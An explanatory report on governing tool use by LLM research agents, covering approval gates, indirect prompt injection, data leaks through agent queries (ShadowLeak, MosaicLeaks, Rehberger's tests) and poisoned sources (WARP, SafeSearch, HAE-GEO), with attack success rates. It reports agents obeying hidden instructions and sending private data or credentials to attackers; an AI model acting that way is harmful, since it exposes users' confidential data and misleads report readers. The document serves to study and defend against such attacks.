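# Tool governance and human approval gates for LLM research agents

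## What a research agent does and where its actions can be controlled

A research agent is a language model that repeatedly plans, searches, reads sources and writes a report, calling software tools on its own. Well-known commercial versions are the Deep Research products of OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. These can visit hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes and return a structured report with citations, according to *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Peking University. Many agents can also reach private material. For example, Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025) announced a research mode that searches a user's work documents as well as the web. Some agents can also send messages or change data.

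A research agent can misuse a tool, leak private data or repeat a false claim that someone planted for it to find. Tool governance is the set of rules that determine which tools an agent may use, on which data and with whose permission. These rules are enforced mostly by ordinary software outside the model. One such rule is a human approval gate, which holds an action until a person allows or refuses it.

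### A run from request to report

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to compare three suppliers of laboratory freezers and email a one-page summary to a colleague the analyst names. The agent may use the public web and a folder of confidential quotes. Its four tools are search, which sends a query to a search engine and returns a list of results; fetch, which retrieves the page at a web address; read_file, which opens a document in the folder; and send_email, which sends a message.

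A research agent may clarify the request or propose a plan before it starts searching. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Deep research*, an intermediate model in ChatGPT asks the user clarifying questions and then rewrites the answers into a longer, more exact prompt. Developers who call the research model directly get neither step, and the model "simply starts researching". OpenAI's help page for users, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, also describes a proposed research plan that the user can edit before the run. Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* describes a setting that developers can turn on to make the agent return a plan and wait for approval. If the setting is off, the agent starts work immediately.

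For the freezers, the plan might split the question into price, energy use, temperature stability and warranty. The agent writes queries for each, looks through the results and fetches some of the pages. It may repeat this tens or hundreds of times in one session. After each round it decides whether to follow up a point, try a different approach, read more of one source or stop.

The agent then has to weigh what it found. A manufacturer's data sheet may give one figure for energy use, a reseller's page another and the confidential quote a third. Luo and colleagues treat fetching and weighing as separate stages because fetching the wrong material and relying on the wrong material are different kinds of security failure. They note that most existing systems leave the weighing to the model's implicit assessment of which sources are authoritative, consistent and recent.

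The agent writes the report last. Citations make a report look checkable, but Luo and colleagues cite a 2023 measurement of generative search engines in which the citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. Those systems are now old and the share may well have changed, but readers probably still trust footnotes without opening them.

### Tool calls and the harness

A language model only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. For send_email, these are a recipient, a subject and a body. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, applies any rules it has and then executes or refuses the call. It returns the result to the model as text, and the model proposes its next step. If the harness does not act on a request to send an email, no email is sent, even if the model writes that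 it is sending one. An agent's actions can therefore be controlled after the model proposes them and before the harness executes them.

The tools often belong to outside services, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for offering them to an agent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, explains the two requests that matter most here, one to list a server's tools and one to invoke a tool. A program placed between the agent and the server can intercept both and apply rules before it forwards anything. Yan built one that forwards a call, asks the user about it or blocks it. Yan points out that any such arrangement is weakened by the lack of a central authority to verify that a tool's name and description fully describe what the tool does.

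A rule in the harness differs from an instruction to the model, even when the wording is the same. In October 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT the ability to fill in forms and send messages through a user's Chrome browser. In one of the company's examples, according to NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Can Now Fill Out Forms And Send Messages In Chrome* (2026), the user asks it to complete a registration form and "stop before submitting". The model will probably follow that instruction, but a harness rule would hold the submission even if it didn't.

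There is some experimental evidence that the software around the model affects an agent's security. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight agent designs and attacked each gradually over many turns of conversation. They counted a security break when the record of a run showed, for example, a call to an unauthorised tool, a forbidden argument, or an action taken on instructions from a source without the authority to give them. The mean break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. These rates are a poor guide to current products, because the tasks came from a set of 91 factual questions and the model is well behind those of late 2026. But because every design used the same model, the differences between them must come largely from how they handle planning, memory, tools and delegation.

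Puppala and colleagues could count violations only because they recorded every tool call in each run, along with its arguments, its time and a fingerprint of the result. The finished report would not have been enough, because a summary of freezer prices can be entirely correct even if the agent opened files it should not have opened during the run. OpenAI's API returns a similar list of the searches, page visits, code executions and MCP calls behind an answer.

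### Reading is also acting

Unlike send_email, the search, fetch and read_file tools don't change anything, but search and fetch can still send confidential information outside the firm. The agent sends each search query to the company that runs the search engine, and each web address to whoever runs the site. Suppose the agent opens a confidential quote, finds an unusually low price, and searches the web for the supplier's name and offer to see whether the price is normal for that product model. The agent has then disclosed both to the search company, even though nobody attacked the system.

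OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* acknowledges that a model may send more data to an MCP server than the user expected or intended. In Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a security researcher describes seeing something similar. ChatGPT's research agent was working on private tickets in a project tracker when it combined details of a production service and its credentials from several tickets into a single query.

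An agent's queries can reveal private information to an outsider. The survey by Luo and colleagues describes MosaicLeaks, a collection of 1,001 research tasks that require both private company documents and the public web. A second model, given only the log of the agent's queries, could infer what the research was about, the answers to private questions and claims made in the documents. Agents that performed better on the tasks tended to include more context in their queries, and so leaked more. Another study in the survey found that an observer could infer hidden prompts and characteristics of the user without seeing the queries, using the sequence of sites visited and technical data about the network traffic.

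In its developer guide, OpenAI requires approval for MCP tools to be turned off in deep research, reasoning that search and fetch are read-only and human review therefore adds "lesser value". But the same guide warns that search queries can leak private data. It advises developers to check the arguments of tool calls, or to research the public web in one run and the private data in another that has no web access. Both passages are defensible, because a read-only call leaves the data source unchanged but still sends its operator a request, which may contain private data. The number of searches is a better argument against asking a person to approve each one.

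Reading also affects the agent itself. Later queries depend on what the agent has already read, so a page about a compressor recall will lead it to search for more about the recall, even if the recall never happened. A page may also contain text that the model takes as an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

### How a research agent differs from its neighbours

Retrieval-augmented generation is older and simpler than a research agent. Software looks up passages once, usually in a curated collection and with the user's own question as the query, and a model answers from them. In the freezer example, it would search the folder of quotes once. Nothing in the quotes could cause a second search, and if the collection were on the firm's own machines, no query would go to an outside search engine. A research agent can search more widely, but what it reads can cause further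 searches, and its queries can go to outside search engines. It also writes at length, and Luo and colleagues observe that a polluted conclusion may appear among dozens of correct citations, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

Agents that operate websites are related to research agents. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the help page for a product that the company has since withdrawn, describes an agent that takes screenshots of a browser window, clicks buttons and fills in forms. On sites where the user has logged in, it can also share files or change account settings. The typical harm from such an agent is a wrong action, whereas with a research agent it has been a misleading report that someone believes.

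The distinction between read-only research and taking action has become less clear. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) describes an agent that combines deep research with the ability to operate websites. Its replacement gathers information and acts across a user's apps and files, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). Anthropic's Claude could not create or modify emails in December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*, but by August 2026 it could send them, 9to5Google reported. Some research remains read-only. In late November 2026, OpenAI still limited ChatGPT's deep research mode to the read actions of connected apps.

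The freezer agent, with its web access, its confidential folder and its send_email tool, belongs to the newer, combined kind.

### Five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where text or requests pass between parties that cannot simply rely on each other. Luo and colleagues identify five around a research agent.

| Boundary | What meets there | In the freezer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| B1, user | The person making the request and the agent | The analyst's request, which in other hands could be malicious |
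| B2, web | The agent and pages or rankings it does not control | A supplier's product page, a forum post about compressor failures |
| B3, search service | The agent's searches and those who can fill the results or watch the queries | An advertisement among the results, the search company's query log |
| B4, feedback | Evidence already read and the plan for the next step | A page about a recall that leads to more searches about it |
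| B5, report | The report and the people or agents who use it | The colleague who chooses a supplier from the summary |

B2 is the widest of these and the most studied. B4 is easy to overlook because it runs inside the agent, and researchers have somewhat neglected it. Only 26.5 per cent of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded involve the planning stage. None of the 34 covers an attacker who controls the supply chain, such as the search interface or a tool server.

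The scheme fits agents that mostly read, but for the freezer run it doesn't separately address the confidential folder or the send_email tool. The folder's contents must not move outward across B2 or B3. The agent is meant to use send_email to send the summary across B5, but a wrong address would send the same text to a stranger, and the email can't be recalled.

### Where control can act

Control can act at four moments, in this order: before the run, at each call, at a human decision and at the report.

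Before the run, the analyst or an administrator decides what the agent will be able to do. ChatGPT's deep research, for example, lets a user restrict the search to a list of sites. The analyst could also leave out send_email and forward the summary by hand, which takes a minute and prevents the agent from sending it to the wrong address. Plan review also happens at this stage, but a plan describes only what the agent intends to look into. Because later queries depend on what the agent reads, someone who approves the plan has not yet seen any of the calls.

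The harness can check the tool and arguments of each call against fixed rules. It might allow the agent to open files only from the folder of quotes and send email only to the colleague's address. OpenAI also lets developers limit the total number of calls in a run, and suggests using a second model to inspect each call and return "block" or "allow". ChatGPT Work has such a reviewer for what OpenAI calls important actions.

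When the rules don't settle whether a call may run, the harness stops and shows it to a person, who decides. By default, Anthropic requires the user's explicit approval for each action Claude takes through its Gmail, Calendar and Drive connectors. In Auto mode, these actions can run without approval unless an automated check flags them or the user's organisation requires it, and Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss risky actions. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a similar pattern for the company's personal assistants, which can draft an email and wait for approval before sending it. The freezer run needs one such stop, at send_email, with the recipient and full text shown, because stopping at every search could require a hundred approvals.

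The report is the last place to catch a mistake. A reader can compare its claims with their sources, and software can screen links before anyone opens them, because the address of a link or an image may itself contain private data. These checks can keep a false energy figure from reaching the colleague, but they can't undo an earlier query that disclosed a supplier's price. They are also too late if the harness has already sent the summary, so in the freezer run the analyst has to check the text while send_email is waiting for approval.

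## Instructions hidden in sources and the leaking of private data

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output, and the user usually never sees them. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this attack agent hijacking. An injection can change what a report claims or which actions an agent takes, but most documented cases are thefts of private data.

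### How a sentence on a page becomes a tool call

Suppose a reseller's page about laboratory freezers contains an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for AI agents to look up the buyer's other quotes and send them to the reseller's site. An agent comparing freezers for an analyst fetches the page. The harness then adds the page's text to the model's context, alongside the developer's rules, the analyst's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls.

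The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything given to a language model reaches it as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. The harness can label which part came from the user and which from a web page, and developers train models to give the user's part more weight. But the labels are also just text, and the training only makes models tend to favor the user's part, so they sometimes fail to do so.

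Developers can't simply train a model to ignore every direction it finds in a source, because research depends on following some of them. A manufacturer's page may refer readers to a data sheet for the energy figures, and a good agent will open the data sheet. The reseller's hidden sentence looks much the same to the model because it also seems to give a useful next step for the task.

If the model follows the hidden instruction, it writes a call to read_file to get the quotes, then a call to fetch with a URL on the reseller's site that contains the prices. Both calls are well formed, and neither records which sentence prompted it. The harness executes them unless it has a rule against the combination. It opens the folder with the analyst's credentials, so the file service receives a valid request from an authorised account. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*,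 the log of such a theft shows only a successful, authorised call.

In computer security, this has long been called the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. Here, the agent can open the analyst's folder on behalf of the reseller, who has no access to it. The risk is greater for agents built into web browsers. The security firm Trail of Bits found in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that these agents automatically reuse the user's logged-in sessions, so a hostile page could make them collect data from other sites where the user has an account.

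Vetting the tools doesn't solve this. Anthropic points out that a connector to a code-hosting service can pass every malware check and still load a file that an attacker wrote. An attacker's instructions can also arrive through the user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee by email to paste a prepared prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with a request to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes could not detect the attack, because the request came from the user.

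### Three conditions for the theft of data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta, and the freezer agent has all three parts of it.

Besides the confidential quotes, the agent may have access to private data that the analyst hasn't considered. For example, chat products often keep memories of earlier conversations. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude's memories.

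The untrusted content includes every page the agent fetches and the suppliers' quotes, because a supplier who expects an agent to read a quote could hide an instruction in it. A document can thus be both confidential and untrusted. The same is true of email, since anyone can send a message to an inbox that an agent reads.

An agent can send private data out through send_email, search and fetch. In September 2025 Abi Raghuram reported an attack on the agent in Notion, a workplace document service, in which a PDF led the agent to put clients' names and revenues into a web search. Paul's attack used fetch. Anthropic had restricted Claude's fetch tool to addresses that the user had typed, the search tool had returned, or an already fetched page had linked to. Claude's choice of which links to follow revealed the private information. Anthropic has since stopped allowing the tool to follow links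 from fetched pages.

Restricting who can receive email does not always prevent private data from leaking. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email users at their own address without approval. These messages could contain images stored on outside servers, and opening a message sent those servers a request that could carry private data.

An attacker needs all three conditions to steal the quotes, although an injection can do other harm when one is missing.

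| Condition removed | Change to the freezer run | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The agent has no access to the folder | Reveal the analyst's request, or put a false claim in the summary |
| Untrusted text | The agent reads only documents that the firm's own staff wrote | Very little, unless someone inside the firm plants it, but the agent can't do the comparison |
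| Channel outward | The agent has no search, fetch or send_email once it has opened the folder | Distort the summary that the analyst reads |

Willison thinks the outward channel is generally the easiest to remove, by limiting where the agent can send data (egress control). Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests in this way. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions can still reach the model in this mode and affect its answers.

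### ShadowLeak

In June 2025, the security company Radware reported to OpenAI an attack that met all three conditions. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the attack worked against ChatGPT's deep research agent when a user had connected the agent to Gmail and the web. The private data were the messages in the inbox, one of which contained an employee's name and address. The untrusted text was an email from the attacker, with instructions formatted so that a person would not notice them. The outward channel was the agent's browsing tool.

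The attacker's email had no effect until the user asked for deep research on the day's messages about a new employee. The agent then read both emails, took the name and address from the genuine one, and requested a page from the attacker's server with those details encoded in the URL. The attacker needed only the server's request log to read them. The user had not clicked on anything or approved the page request.

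In earlier attacks of this kind, data leaked when the chat window displayed an image from the attacker's site, so the request came from the user's browser. ShadowLeak's request came from OpenAI's servers, so it bypassed the company's web gateway, laptop monitoring software and browser policies, which cover traffic from the company's own devices. The chat window showed no sign of the request either. Radware also noticed that ChatGPT would display images only from a limited set of sites, but found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open.

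Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. After several revisions, the company reported a 100 per cent success rate in repeated tests, but didn't say how many it ran. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025 and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware wasn't told of the fix at the time, and it doesn't explain what OpenAI changed. In most of the similar cases Willison has collected, the vendor blocked the route by which data left, which doesn't make the model less likely to follow hidden instructions. Radware, which sells protection for agents, argues that the same attack would work through cloud drives, calendars and other connectors, but it demonstrated only the Gmail version.

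### Leaks between connected services

In a test described on his site, Embrace The Red, Johann Rehberger connected ChatGPT's deep research to a project tracker and to a tool server he had built that logged everything it received. OpenAI required the server to offer exactly two tools, search and fetch, which keeps the agent away from tools that change or delete data. When Rehberger asked for a table of open issues, the agent sent his server a query containing credentials from the tracker.

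Rehberger planted instructions in the tickets and in his server's description of its tools to make a leak more likely, so his demonstration doesn't show how often an agent would leak such details unprompted. One of the planted instructions made ChatGPT write its queries in the voice of a caveman, which made the influence easy to see. ChatGPT also seemed to start looking for a tool to post a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, which Rehberger hadn't planned. One ticket still contained an instruction from an old test of a different agent.

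Rehberger explains that all the connected services share one trust boundary, so the agent may use what it reads in one to query another. OpenAI acknowledged this in its documentation for web search, which then used both Bing and Shopify. The user can see the queries in an activity pane, but a run often lasts more than ten minutes, and few people will watch it throughout. If the analyst connected a delivery-cost calculator to the freezer agent, the company that runs the calculator might receive parts of the quotes.

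### What an observer can learn from queries alone

*MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella et al., 2026) measures how much private data leaks through an agent's search queries without any attacker-written text. It assumes an observer, who could be the search company or anyone with access to its logs, who sees the agent's web queries in order but not the private documents, the agent's reasoning or its answers.

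Each of the 1,001 tasks is a chain of short questions, and each question after the first depends on the previous answer. In 790 of the tasks, the chain mixes private company documents with public web pages; nearly all the others use only private documents. In one example, the agent must find out how much a grocer's online traffic grew in 2020. It runs two web searches that name the grocer and the year, then finds the answer, 15 per cent, in a company document. The next question depends on that figure, so the agent includes it in a third search. Each query reveals little alone, but through what is called the mosaic effect, an observer who sees all three can work out that the grocer's traffic grew by 15 per cent.

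In the hardest test, the observer, a second language model, had to make true claims about the company without questions to guide it. The headline leakage rate is the share of runs in which the observer got at least one answer or claim fully or partly right.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, had a leakage rate of 34.0 per cent. The researchers then trained it with rewards for searching in the right place and retrieving the right document. The share of chains it solved completely rose from 48.7 to 59.3 per cent, but leakage also rose, to 51.8 per cent. Some of the improvement came from searching more. The average number of web queries per chain rose from 3.8 to 7.4, and each additional query gave the observer more information. The training did not penalise the model for putting confidential figures in queries, and a specific query is often the quickest way to find a specific page.

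Performance can improve without more leakage. When the researchers added a penalty for revealing queries, the model solved 58.1 per cent of the chains and leaked in only 6.5 per cent of runs. At 5.1 queries per chain, it still made more than the untrained model, but it named the company in 16.8 per cent of them, compared with 42.9 per cent before. Instructing the untrained model not to leak worked much less well, leaving its leak rate at 25.5 per cent, and the effect varied widely among the six models tested.

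The absolute rates are less informative than the comparison between them. The tasks cover only three companies and ask for answers of a few words, whereas a research agent usually writes a long report. The observer saw every query from a single task, which is close to a worst case. But a stronger observer inferred more. With Claude Opus 4.7 as observer and judge on 100 of the tasks, leakage was 52.0 per cent before training, 75.7 per cent after training for performance and 14.3 per cent with the privacy penalty.

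### How often injections succeed

Many published success rates for injections come from tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company. On its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, about 0.1 per cent of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to earlier failures, the success rate was around 5 to 6 per cent.

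Anthropic has since replaced that benchmark because its models had almost stopped failing it, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Anthropic developed the new one with Gray Swan and government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. It has 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating screen interfaces, and draws on 1,130 attacks. The latest figures for other companies' models come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports some of them.

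| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Test | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | Agent Red Teaming | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Newer benchmark | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Newer benchmark | TechFeed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 2.3% within 15 | Frontier Hazard Tracker | iAfrica |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | – | 94.3% within 15 | Frontier Hazard Tracker | iAfrica |

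The choice of model matters a great deal. A firm that runs its own research agent on an open model such as Nemotron may face a very different risk from a user of Claude or Gemini. The system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, instructions hidden in content that agents process had an average success rate of 3.77 per cent, compared with about 0.05 per cent for attacks typed directly into the chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

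Failure rates from different tests are hard to compare, even for the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 failed 0.5 per cent of single attempts on the newer benchmark. VentureBeat reported that it failed 7.03 per cent in a coding environment against a Gray Swan tool that adapts its attacks, or 2.09 per cent with additional safeguards. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 human attackers made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models without the user noticing, and every model failed at least once.

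Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from another company, Trajectory Labs. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It tested each agent with and without automated review, in which software checks actions in place of the user. With review, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Without review, the success rates were 0.09 per cent on average for the Claude models and 19.03 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

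The test is stronger because Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model that was not among those tested, so every model faced them for the first time. But attacks that have not been tuned to a model probably understate what a determined attacker could do to it. Both agents also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs that lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results.

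A result of zero also doesn't show that the true rate is zero. If the 720 attempts were independent, the true rate for attacks like these could still be as high as about 0.4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But ten runs of the same scenario will often turn out the same way. If they always did, the test would amount to only 72 attempts, and the limit would be about 4 per cent. Neither figure applies to kinds of attack that the test left out. Heaton (2026) writes in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that in late August 2026 Rehberger reported success rates of roughly 60 to 80 per cent, on a small sample, with a targeted attack on Claude Code in the same mode. Willison had already asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

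### Why a low rate does not settle the risk

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.1 per cent, that chance is 9.5 per cent after 100 attempts, but the measured figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 5 to 6 per cent. For the older Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten (the formula predicts 38) and 63 per cent after 100 (the formula predicts 99). Attempts are evidently not independent, probably because some targets resist almost everything, but the risk still grows considerably with repetition.

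Most pages about freezers contain no hidden instructions, and an agent that reads 300 pages in a run will probably find none. But the agent chooses pages by relevance, so an attacker can attract it by writing a page that matches the questions buyers ask. If the agent follows links from that page to others on the same site, the attacker gets several attempts in one run.

Unlike the analyst, the attacker can benefit from a low success rate, because a single page can reach every agent that researches freezers. If 10,000 of them read it, a success rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about ten thefts. This is why Willison considers even 99 per cent protection a failing grade in security.

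An attacker can also test and refine an injection before using it. Radware's researchers failed repeatedly before they found a version that worked every time, and those earlier failures would not have protected a user who received the final version. Average success rates include many weak attacks that a real attacker would discard. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a similar gap for small models trained to resist injections. Standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time, but attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 attempts exploited up to 10 per cent of 40 known weak spots.

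Most of these figures also come from agents that write code, call tools or operate a browser. Luo and colleagues found that none of the 34 studies they coded had tested a commercial product from end to end with poisoned sources. The success rate of injections during a long research run with access to private files is therefore largely unknown. Tests of hidden instructions also don't cover pages that mislead an agent without instructing it. The analyst can at least know in advance what data an injection could expose, because the agent can't leak the quotes if it can't open their folder.

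## Sources manipulated to change the conclusions of a report

If the analyst removes the freezer agent's access to the confidential folder and to send_email, the agent can only search the web, fetch pages and write. It can still recommend the wrong freezer if a reseller has planted some of the pages it reads. Each search and fetch is a permitted call with ordinary arguments, so the harness does not block them. The harm comes later, when the colleague trusts the summary and places an order.

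Source manipulation means planting or editing content to change an agent's conclusions. The content may include an instruction, as in a prompt injection, but it doesn't need one. Much of the technique comes from marketing, where generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing web pages so that AI systems find and cite them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026), a study of defences for AI search engines, treats honest and malicious GEO as using the same mechanism with different intent. A manipulated page may contain no false statements or instructions, so a filter that checks for these will miss it.

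*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang et al., 2026) describes a televised consumer investigation from March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. When they asked chatbots for recommendations, several listed the nonexistent product among their top choices.

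### How planted evidence reaches an agent

Manipulators differ mainly in what they can publish or change.

| Method | What the manipulator does | In the freezer comparison |
|---|---|---|
| New pages | Publishes pages that must compete for a place in the search results | A reseller sets up a review site that favours its own freezer |
| Small edits to trusted pages | Adds text to a page that agents already read | The reseller posts a comment in an old forum thread about compressors |
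| Inserted search results | Controls a place in the list of results, through an advertisement or a malicious search tool | A fake test report appears beside the genuine results |
| Coordinated false agreement | Publishes several pages that seem to confirm one another | A ranking, a certificate and buyers' reviews all come from the reseller |
| True but distracting evidence | Supplies accurate facts about a slightly different question | A page gives correct energy figures for a smaller freezer in the same range |

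In all five cases, the agent turns somebody else's content into its own claim or recommendation. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) calls this failure endorsement. Research on the five cases is uneven. Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues coded, 23 assume an attacker who publishes pages, three assume one who edits existing pages, and two assume one who controls places in the search results.

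Accurate evidence can mislead an agent if it answers a different question and the agent doesn't notice. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), Luo and colleagues gave search agents factual material about a question close to the one asked. The agents sometimes gave the answer to that question instead, and accuracy fell by a modest 5.9 percentage points on average. Fact-checking each page would not have caught the problem, because the material was true. The experimenters supplied the material themselves, so the result doesn't measure how often a real search would return it.

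### Small edits to pages that agents already read

An attacker who publishes a new page doesn't know what the agent will search for, so the agent may never find the page. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, avoided this problem by looking for pages that agents find anyway. They ran 176 questions through three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all using GPT-4o-mini. The questions covered 11 topics, including antivirus software, restaurants and how to cancel a broadband contract.

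Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, most often Reddit. The agents kept retrieving the same few pages, however the question was worded. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

The attack, called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning), adds a short recommendation for an invented product or business to one of these pages. To avoid polluting the live web, the researchers put software between each agent and the search engine. When an agent's own searches returned the chosen page, the software added about 13 words to the snippet shown with the result, and otherwise it changed nothing.

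| Share of runs | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent received the edited text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report cited the edited page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Report named the invented entity | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| Report named it, counting only runs that received the text | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract says the attacker's text was retrieved in 57 to 76 per cent of runs and cited in 38 to 51 per cent of reports, and other work repeats those figures. In the detailed results, however, the second range is the share of reports that named the invented entity, not the share that cited the text, and it covers only runs that had received the text (the last row above). Across all runs, 34 to 61 per cent of reports cited the edited page and 22 to 37 per cent named the entity.

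How well the planted text worked depended heavily on the subject. Agents that received it named an invented roadside assistance service in 45 to 100 per cent of runs, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are more sceptical of unknown cryptocurrencies. For weight-loss supplements, no agent received the planted text, because almost no user-written pages came up repeatedly in the searches.

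Giving the agents whole pages instead of snippets only partly protected them. In a further test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads. This planted text made up at most 4 per cent of what an agent retrieved, but agents that received it still named the invented entity in 30 to 53 per cent of runs.

GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one might discount a lone forum comment more often. The researchers could not attack commercial products without planting text on the live web, so they only counted those products' citations. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 per cent (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's product. The two products may therefore differ greatly in exposure, although pages that an agent doesn't cite can also influence it.

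After a draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a forum on medical supplements reported that people were already posting material intended to sway AI answers. The researchers then simulated an attack of this kind and put 460 questions from supplement users to Co-STORM. In 10 per cent of its reports, the agent recommended a compound that doesn't exist.

### One false page among genuine results

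*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the genuine pages a research agent reads outweigh a single false one. It used 300 cases in five categories: advertising, bias, harmful output, prompt injection and misinformation. For each case, the researchers generated one unreliable web page and added it to the end of the genuine results from the agent's first search. Every agent saw the same page for a given case, and the researchers did not instruct the page generator to be persuasive.

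Among the 17 models, the manipulation succeeded most often against GPT-4.1-mini, in 90.5 per cent of runs with the simplest design, which searches once with the user's exact words and is hardly a research agent. The rate for the same model was 77.8 per cent when it could choose to make up to three searches, and 57.4 per cent with a deep research design that split up the question and searched in rounds. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with optional searches, the rate was 4.6 per cent.

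These rates measure how easily a bad page misleads an agent that has already reached it, and Dong and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency of failure in ordinary use. They also kept only cases that had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B, which raises the rates. Ordinary searches still carry a risk, since 4.3 per cent of the top results in a sample of 8,933 came from content farms or similar sites.

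Misinformation was much harder to resist than hidden instructions. In the deep research design, GPT-4.1-mini failed in 9.4 per cent of runs with hidden instructions and 77.2 per cent of runs with misinformation. Unlike a command, a false energy figure has no recognisable form that distinguishes it from other figures.

Additional searches helped when the agent made them. When the researchers forced the agent with optional searches to use its whole allowance, the manipulation's success rate fell from 49.9 per cent with three searches to 36.7 per cent with nine. When GPT-4.1-mini could choose how many searches to make, it failed in about 74 per cent of runs whatever the allowance, because it usually stopped early. Later searches can correct the first one here because the false page appeared only once. A manipulator with several pages can remove that advantage.

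### False agreement between sources

Bi and colleagues built a benchmark, HAE-GEO, to measure what happens when false evidence seems to have support. They gave ten agents 120 shopping questions and a collection of 72,039 genuine web pages. To these they added 770 false pages promoting invented brands, in three versions that differed only in how they presented the same false claims on the same number of pages. The first version only asserted the claim, often in a personal post. The second placed it in something like a buying guide or ranking. The third surrounded it with ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback that appeared to confirm it.

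An agent counted as fooled if it came across an invented brand and then recommended it in its final answer, even as "worth considering". Here are the rates for six of the ten, with an ordinary prompt:

| Model | Bare assertion | Natural context | Apparent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
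| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

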